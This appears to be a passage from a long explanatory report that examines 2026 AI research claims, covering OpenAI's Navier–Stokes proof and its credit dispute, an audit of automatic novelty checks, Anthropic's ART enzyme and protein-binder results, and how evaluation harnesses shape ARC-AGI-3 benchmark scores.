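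Some of the criticism was too dismissive. Scientific American wrote that Astra's proof had pasted together ideas from the literature and that the model had succeeded through patience, without a profound leap. Much good mathematics fits that description. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, point out that human science is incremental and that even papers people consider highly novel are not new in every contribution. Thom, whose theorem the proof uses, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Group theorists have since built on it. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Kun and Thom have strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio has constructed a non-sofic group with further desirable properties.

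The announcement also suggested that Astra could do what earlier models could not. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic tested this by giving the same ten problems to Claude Fable, which was already available. It solved five of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and only one of its arguments was essentially the same as Astra's. This doesn't diminish the theorems, but it weakens the case for a leap in ability, and thezvi thinks OpenAI should have run its own earlier model, Sol, on the problems for comparison. Alpöge did have the advantage of already knowing that an AI could solve these ten problems.

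### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it need not. In the proof's solution to the equations, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised it in Lean.

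About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had solved several related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Their main result was a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most specialists had been using computer simulations to look for breakdowns, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked analytically. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined the layers into a single solution that blows up. However, the forces might no longer be smooth once combined. By 2023 the pair had a breakdown for a version of the Euler equations, but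 only with a rough force. Both AI-assisted teams supplied the step from a rough force to a smooth one, which the prize problem requires.

OpenAI's theorem was new, but the strategy behind it was already in print, and the first version of the paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) pointed this out on Mastodon the next morning. She reported, from memory and from archived copies in the Wayback Machine, that OpenAI had replaced the file on the evening of September 8, and that the original was a page shorter and lacked the citations. This is the easiest complaint in the dispute for an outsider to check.

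Other mathematicians praised the result and also credited the earlier work behind it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and adds that it follows a strategy closely related to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

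Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and then used the same method to attack the full problem. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he wanted to know whether the drafts had reached the model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI employees told him the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer when he asked about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

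OpenAI confirmed part of this. It had begun work on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It said that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. But it added that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

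The next evening the company was much firmer, telling the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period covers August, when he and Alpöge made their breakthrough. The statement does not mention Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's.

OpenAI also argued that the proofs differ significantly. The Euler proofs clearly do, since OpenAI's agents found a breakdown with no outside force and the pair's result needs one, but that difference has little bearing on OpenAI's disputed Navier–Stokes proof. That proof did follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The agents could have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public papers,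 since they could read a stored copy of the internet. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that private drafts leaked, though it does make the missing citations in the first version look worse.

The two sides also disagree about what they said in private. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck said in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for asking why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck had acted with integrity. No independent process has tested either version.

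There is less disagreement about priority. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result, claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself, and does not intend to claim the prize. TNW lists facts that could answer the question about training data: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether data from those plans was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The plan matters because OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while personal account users have to opt out, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explains.

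In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input", but OpenAI's published account describes a good deal of steering. Its staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler success, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that succeeded, and Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. He also said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If so, people directed the search, but the mathematical ideas came from the agents and the papers they read.

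The result is also narrower than "AI solves Navier–Stokes" suggests. It concerns a fluid under an outside force, which the official problem statement allows, and does not settle whether an unforced fluid can break down in the same way. Two weeks later, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

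### What automatic novelty checks catch

"AI scientist" systems generate research ideas and sometimes carry them out. They require far more novelty judgments than experts could make, so most include an automatic check. Typically, the check searches a database of papers for similar work and uses a language model to assess whether any of it is too close to the idea. Some systems discard ideas that fail, while others only score or rank them.

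A novelty check can err by passing an old idea or rejecting a new one. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an audit that measured both errors in seven existing checks, along with their own check, ClaimNov. The audit used 1,060 research proposals in four sets.

To test old ideas, the researchers took 100 machine-learning papers that appeared after March 2026, too recent for the judging model to have seen in training. A language model rewrote each paper as four research proposals, with changes ranging from a different voice to a complete restructuring around a different theoretical starting point. Each proposal could share at most 2% of its six-word sequences with the original. The researchers dropped five papers for technical reasons, which left 380 proposals. They gave each check a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original, then repeated the test with the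 original removed. A good check should reject the proposal the first time and pass it the second.

To collect new ideas, the researchers had a model generate 3,000 proposals based on papers from a 2025 conference. They kept 400 that contained something later papers established and nothing that a model could find in the closest earlier papers.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected with the original removed (of 380) | New ideas wrongly rejected |
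|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw word filter | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter in the first row caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so its rejections carry almost no information. ScholarEval had no false rejections because it rejected nothing. Liu and colleagues had to choose the pass marks for ScholarEval and ResearchAgent and add a final verdict to AI-Scientist-v2, so these rows partly reflect their choices. Among the existing checks, only CoI-Agent did well at both catching disguised papers and avoiding false rejections. ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is small, and it was not statistically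 significant once the researchers accounted for many proposals coming from the same source papers.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into between one and four claims and compares each with similar claims from earlier papers. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete coverage), and the program converts a rating *ℓ* into *e* = (*ℓ* − 1)/4. With the closest matches first, the novelty of a claim is

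1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Suppose ten earlier claims come up, one of which completely covers the new claim while the other nine are unrelated. The formula then gives a novelty of about 0.5. A single earlier paper is enough to make a claim old, so the score alone is a poor measure of novelty. In the last stage, a stronger language model reads the claims, the matching papers and the ratings, and decides whether the proposal as a whole should pass. Without it, ClaimNov caught 349 of the disguised papers instead of 367.

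Checking novelty claim by claim suits cases like the Astra results, where a new theorem contains an old argument. Liu and colleagues simulated this by inserting one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas. A checker should pass each idea as new and name the earlier paper. ClaimNov passed 91 and CoI-Agent 76, but ClaimNov named the right paper for only 18 of those 91. Combining its verdict with an ordinary keyword search raised that number to 67.

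The last set came from 160 conference submissions for which a human reviewer had said that a particular earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. From pools of about 20 papers, ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first in only 21% of cases. Picking the paper whose overall text was most similar did better, at 37%.

All the proposals concerned AI research in English, and nobody has shown that the results apply to pure mathematics. The same model wrote and judged the disguises, which could bias the scores. A bigger limitation is that the researchers always put the original paper in the pool when they tested whether a check could catch a copy. In October 2025 the relevant papers were scattered across the mathematical literature, and Bloom had missed them. If a search found the right paper 60% of the time and ClaimNov then recognised it 97% of the time, together they would catch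 only about 58% of old ideas.

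## Laboratory candidates announced as discoveries

Mathematicians can check a new theorem by reading its proof or running a program. A biologist or chemist who predicts that a molecule exists, or that it has a certain effect, has to make it and measure it, which can take weeks or months. Anthropic noted in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast. In slower fields, companies often announce a result before the deciding experiments are done, and they can claim more than their work has shown.

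### From candidate to discovery

A candidate produced by a computer begins as a prediction. Before anyone can use it, experiments have to confirm that it exists and then show what it does.

CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, took decades to go through these steps. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Experiments in 2007 showed that the repeats are part of an immune system against viruses. A method for aiming the system's cutting enzyme at a chosen stretch of DNA followed in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023.

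| Step | New crystal | New enzyme system | Designed protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A calculation gives it a low energy | A database search finds unusual genes side by side | A model predicts that it will stick to a target |
| Existence confirmed | Chemists make it and identify its structure | Living cells or viruses carry the genes and switch them on | The protein, once made, sticks to the target |
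| Function shown | It conducts, magnetises or catalyses | Tests show what the system does for its host | Sticking to the target changes what the target does |
| Use shown | It improves a battery or other device | It works as a laboratory tool or a treatment | It works as a drug or a diagnostic test |

The word "discovery" is easy to misread because it fits any row of the table. Other words fit only particular rows, since people expect a "material" to have a use and a "gene-editing system" to edit genes. A writer can also imply that a candidate has reached a later step by comparing it with something famous that already has.

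### The 2023 materials claims

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million crystal structures from a system called GNoME, under the title "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning". The company compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

GNoME proposed structures, estimated their energies with a neural network, and checked the promising ones with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. In this kind of work, a compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The 2.2 million structures met this criterion when compared with the compounds in earlier databases, but only about 380,000 still met it in the calculations when they were also compared with one another. So even by the researchers' own criterion, the number of stable new compounds was about a sixth of the number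 in the headlines.

Few of the stable structures had got past prediction when DeepMind used the word "discovered". Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about 0.2%. The percentage is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 380,000 and published their assessment in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. They also objected to the word "materials", since nobody had shown that the compounds had any function. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted structures.

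On the same day as the GNoME paper, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Software picked recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. A machine-learning program interpreted the X-ray pattern, and if the attempt failed, the software chose another recipe. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

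That claim was about existence, so other chemists could test it against the published X-ray data. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues did so, and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. Two problems were the unreliable automated interpretation of the X-ray patterns and the failure to account for disorder. If a compound contains two similar metals, each has its own set of positions in the predicted crystal, but in a real crystal the two may share the same positions at random. The calculations behind the predictions assumed perfect order at absolute zero, whereas the heat of a furnace favours disorder. The ordered and disordered versions give very similar X-ray patterns, often differing mainly by a few faint extra peaks. Schoop, Palgrave and their colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the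 supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

Ceder accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had. He argued that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Much of that demonstration is still valid, since the robots did plan and run syntheses for 17 days. But a laboratory can't discover compounds on its own if it can't reliably identify what it has made.

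### How Claude found an enzyme system

Anthropic's announcement of September 23, 2026 had a firmer basis because it concerned DNA that real viruses carry. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

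A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In ART, the gene for this enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The phages are "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

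Press accounts used slightly different figures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), for instance, gives 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed to 20. The rounding is harmless, but "systems" implies more than "families of possible partner genes", since many of those genes may have nothing to do with the enzyme next to them.

An agent found ART on a side path in the search. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before submitting a report, it counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems and checked earlier papers. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that this is where language models can help most. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features that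 someone chose in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to list. Experts notice such oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

This is good evidence that an AI agent can pick out an unusual feature in a very large dataset, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. To estimate the frequency, readers would need to know what happened to the other 18 reports.

### What the experiments showed

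People did all the laboratory work and found that the virus's DNA array produces several distinct short RNAs. According to Constantin, the report also draws on published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, the short RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA. RNA that abundant probably has a function, but we can't tell what it is from abundance alone.

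In the technical report, the team say they "have not shown that the RT is active", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that compares the report with the announcement. The RT is the reverse transcriptase, the enzyme at the centre of the system, so nobody has yet shown that this enzyme copies anything. The team also have not shown that it works on the RNAs from the array. The report describes what the system does for the phage as "currently unknown".

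Standard experiments could fill these gaps. Biologists can purify the enzyme, give it RNA and look for newly made DNA. They can also disable the enzyme, the partner gene and the array one at a time to see whether the infection changes. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) adds that researchers still have to find out what the short RNAs target and what the partner protein does.

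ART therefore belongs in the second row of the table. The array exists and the virus switches it on, but its function is unknown and it has no demonstrated use.

### The comparison with CRISPR

The phrase "CRISPR-like repeats" in Anthropic's title is accurate as a description of layout. A CRISPR array stores a series of different short sequences, and RNA copies of them guide an enzyme to matching DNA. ART also has a regular array, located next to an enzyme gene, that produces a set of distinct RNAs. But according to Constantin, none of the ART arrays comes with *cas* genes, which are found near CRISPR arrays and encode the proteins that do CRISPR's cutting.

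The announcement also suggests a function for ART. Anthropic wrote that ART's function is unknown, then added in the same sentence that its characteristics had previously occurred together in only a handful of systems, "all of which are programmable", and that those systems cut, copy and paste DNA. Both statements can be true, but a reader will naturally conclude that ART is probably programmable too.

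That is a reasonable hypothesis and a good reason to study ART, but the evidence for it is weak. A handful of systems is a small sample, and it may be biased, because biologists have put the most effort into systems that turned out to be useful. A system with a similar layout but a less interesting function would have attracted less attention.

Yoon and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, which describes the RNAs as "suggesting" a reverse transcriptase system directed by a set of RNAs. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented ART as a molecular machine that might become a new gene-editing method, but Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that its "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear.

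Some of the coverage claimed more than the company did. *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), a digest entry from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes a news story's claim that the viral genes produce enzymes that "work in a new way", although nobody has shown that these enzymes work at all.

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing and Anthropic's best-known outside supporter, read the paper before the announcement and kept his comments to what the data show. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it was worth investigating further. According to 张, he also saw it as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Recul reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing or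 explain the mechanism.

### Who did the discovering

Anthropic's announcement and technical report give different accounts of how much people contributed. In the announcement, the company wrote that its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report divides the project into two phases. Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that the search ran "without human intervention", but that in the later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

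The two accounts are consistent only if the announcement was describing the search alone. Readers can't know that, and would think that nobody at Anthropic had guided the analysis of ART. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic says it is aiming for a way of working in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which sounds closer to what happened. Amodei's phrase, "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", was also more accurate than the company's.

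People also made important decisions before the search began. They chose reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that had already produced valuable tools, and they chose the database and built the harness. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul. He thinks such AI systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed. He thinks the agent took a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data, which he considers a real change. He added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

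Finkelstein and Sudre describe different stages, and the evidence supports both accounts. Nobody told the agent to look for repeats beside that enzyme, so the observation was Claude's. Choosing a promising place to search and turning the observation into a paper took expert help.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes a different part of the claim, that the finding was new. He told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Work on the enzyme alone would not conflict with Anthropic's claim, because the company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified it. Anthropic bases its claim to novelty on the array and the partner protein, writing that Claude "appears to be the first to notice"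 them. But according to Bot Mutiny, Mestre told the newspaper that his team had been "aware of these repeats more than one year ago". He told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding".

His team has not published any of this, but it had shared some of it with Claude. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, and Recul reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He worries that this information helped train later versions of the model. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and accepts that he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

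Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude had not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, who is talking about unpublished work. If both are right, Mestre's team noticed ART before Anthropic did, but Anthropic was the first to describe it publicly. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic could still claim the discovery, but it could not claim that Claude saw something every human had missed.

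The rest of the answer is a flat denial that the model learned from Mestre's files, and no public evidence contradicts it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster raised a similar question about his drafts and OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't settle that one either. Yoon and colleagues offer some indirect evidence supporting Anthropic. Their session transcripts show the agent reading the DNA directly, and the researchers trace its recognition of the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats of any kind, the agent could have spotted the array without having heard of ART. Something in its training could still have made it more inclined to look there.

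Dated drafts could show when Mestre's team knew about the arrays, but they wouldn't show whether the model had learned from them. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the team uploaded anything relevant would test this more directly, but only Anthropic could easily do that.

Others in the field already knew about at least part of the finding. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways. These remarks weaken the claim to novelty but make the result more credible. If separate groups saw the same arrays in the same viruses, the pattern is unlikely to be a mistake by one AI agent.

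### Protein binders tested outside the company

Anthropic announced a different kind of laboratory result five weeks before ART. Its models had designed protein binders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target, so designing a binder can be an early step towards a drug.

This claim was easier to test than the one about ART because the designers knew in advance what counted as success. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview produced 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. They found 354 binders, about 27% of the designs, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate in such campaigns at 10 to 15%. It released its prompts and experimental data, so other researchers can check the counts.

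The testers were independent of the design work but may have had a stake in its success. Adaptyv Bio presented the campaign as a showcase for AI systems that send their designs to automated laboratories, a service it sells. Still, a binding measurement leaves less room for interpretation than a judgment about whether a DNA pattern is interesting.

A target counted as a success if at least one design bound to it, so succeeding on 14 of 15 targets is easier than it sounds. If each design has a 5% chance of binding, the chance of at least one success in 30 designs is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and with 90 designs it is about 99%. One of the 14 successes was BBF-14, an artificial protein for which Claude produced only three binders, all fairly weak. The failure was maltose-binding protein, for which none of 90 designs had confirmed binding. Anthropic had also selected a sixteenth target but left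 it out because the protein clumped together and the data were inconclusive, a sensible reason that it disclosed in a footnote.

Binding strength also matters. Researchers measure it with the dissociation constant *K*, the concentration of free binder at which half the target molecules are occupied. At a concentration *c*, the occupied share is *c*/(*c* + *K*). At 10 nanomolar, a binder with a *K* of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its target, while one with a *K* of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 1%. Anthropic counts a binder as high-affinity if *K* is below 10 nanomolar. Claude designed high-affinity binders for at least six of the targets, and for at least four, its binders matched or beat the best published affinity.

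In the conclusion of its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude could produce binders "that match or surpass the best previously published designs", without repeating that this applied to at least four of the 15 targets. It also wrote that Claude performed as well as leading human experts or better. The main evidence for this comes from competitions that Adaptyv Bio had run. On the target RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs, and its top-ranked design beat the winner. The result is impressive, but nobody gave a group of experts the same time and computing power. In one setup, Claude had up to 2,500 hours on a high-end AI chip for each target.

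Claude also had more help than "minimal human involvement" might suggest. It worked from a protein design prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens and used specialist design programs that other researchers had built. Once the campaigns had started, people approved access requests, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the proteins, but they gave no scientific guidance.

The word "working" in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* is correct if it means only that the proteins bind to their targets. Binding may have no biological effect, because a protein can attach to an unimportant part of its target and leave the target's activity unchanged.

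Opus 4.8 designed small proteins that bind to TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, but the announcement includes no evidence that they block inflammation. Drugs that block TNFα, such as Humira, are among the most important in medicine, and several expert groups have struggled to design binders for it. Anthropic doesn't know why Opus 4.8 succeeded where the more capable Mythos Preview failed. Some of the designs bound the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, which would be useful for animal studies. Anthropic called a high-affinity binder "just the first step" towards a drug-like molecule, and noted that small proteins of this kind are not yet a standard type of drug.

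## What a benchmark score leaves out when it is announced

Anthropic published the number of attempts, the targets and the definition of success for Claude's protein designs, so readers could work out what the 27% success rate meant. Benchmark scores, by contrast, often reach the public as a bare percentage. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

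The score is real, but the announcement leaves out what the games measure, which software surrounded the model, how well people do, and how much the score would change if the test were repeated. Most of these details have usually been published, sometimes in the same document, but the headline omits them.

### From a set of tasks to an ability

Nobody can measure an ability such as reasoning directly, so benchmark makers choose tasks that seem to require it. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well such a test measures what its makers say it does. Announcements tend to omit the tasks and present, for example, a score on school maths problems as a score for reasoning.

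Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how carefully researchers handle this step. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A group of 29 experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

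| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| An uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even among the papers that gave a definition, nearly half defined something experts disagree about, such as harmlessness. About 39% of all the papers chose at least some of their tasks because the data were easy to get. This can limit what a score shows in unexpected ways. If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is little evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward ones.

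These counts describe what the papers contain, so a benchmark whose makers offered no evidence of validity may still be a good one. The counts are also approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Because the review covers conference papers up to 2024, it misses most of the tests that companies and foundations publish themselves.

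Another way to find out what a test measures is to see which other tests rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning tests should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. But for tests of capability, rankings were often about as similar between tests with different labels as between tests with the same label. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is strong in general, but much weaker evidence about its reasoning in particular.

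BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias, is often the only bias test developers report for a new commercial model. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did, so a model may do well on BBQ because it reasons well. Desai and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and some are broad, so weak agreement between two tests with the same label could also mean that their makers define the ability differently.

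The format of the answers can narrow what a test measures too. FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. Each answer is a number or another short expression, which makes grading easy. OpenAI reported that its small model o3-mini solved 32% of the problems. Olympiad problems require proofs, and in the 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former Olympiad medallist did not know of a single recent one that the model could solve, and judged it weaker at school competitions than a good ninth-grader. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, but at the time mathematicians could learn little from the score about how well the model did their kind of mathematics.

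Some of that gap may have come from how OpenAI ran the model. Epoch AI got only 11% in its own test of o3-mini, and suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computing time, and that the two runs might have covered different problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician later explained that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could.

### The same model with different software

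ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, has tested several models in two ways, which makes the effect of the harness easier to see. The benchmark consists of games in which players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. A game can last hundreds of moves, so what a player remembers matters a great deal.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead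 of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of setup. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also lets the model use its developer's own memory features. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the table in ARC Prize's *Results*, and the news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

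| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes which model wins. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 when both use the adapter, but trails it by about 11 points on the standard harness. (ARC Prize's table doesn't name the harness for Fable's 97.7%, but it is probably an adapter score because it is far above the standard score and close to the other adapter scores.) Adapter scores also hide progress because they are already near the maximum. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, Astra gained only 0.1 points with the adapter but 7.6 on the standard harness.

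Which column is more useful depends on the claim. ARC Prize wants a comparison on equal terms and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the standard interface. OpenAI argues that people should test its models with the settings customers use, which is a fair point for anyone choosing a product. Astra's best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. But if an announcement gives 100% without naming the harness, readers can't tell which comparison they are looking at.

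Comparisons over time go wrong for the same reason. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. Subtracting one from the other gives a rise of 92 points in under two months, when the rise on the standard harness was about 55.

Fifty-five points is still enormous, and some critics gave the harness too much credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% to the harness, but the new model clearly accounts for a large part of the 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it much the same memory features.

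Developers also choose how much reasoning a model does. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at "max", and the headline figure is the highest score from six settings. With the adapter, the setting made little difference, with all six scores between 96.7% and 99.9%.

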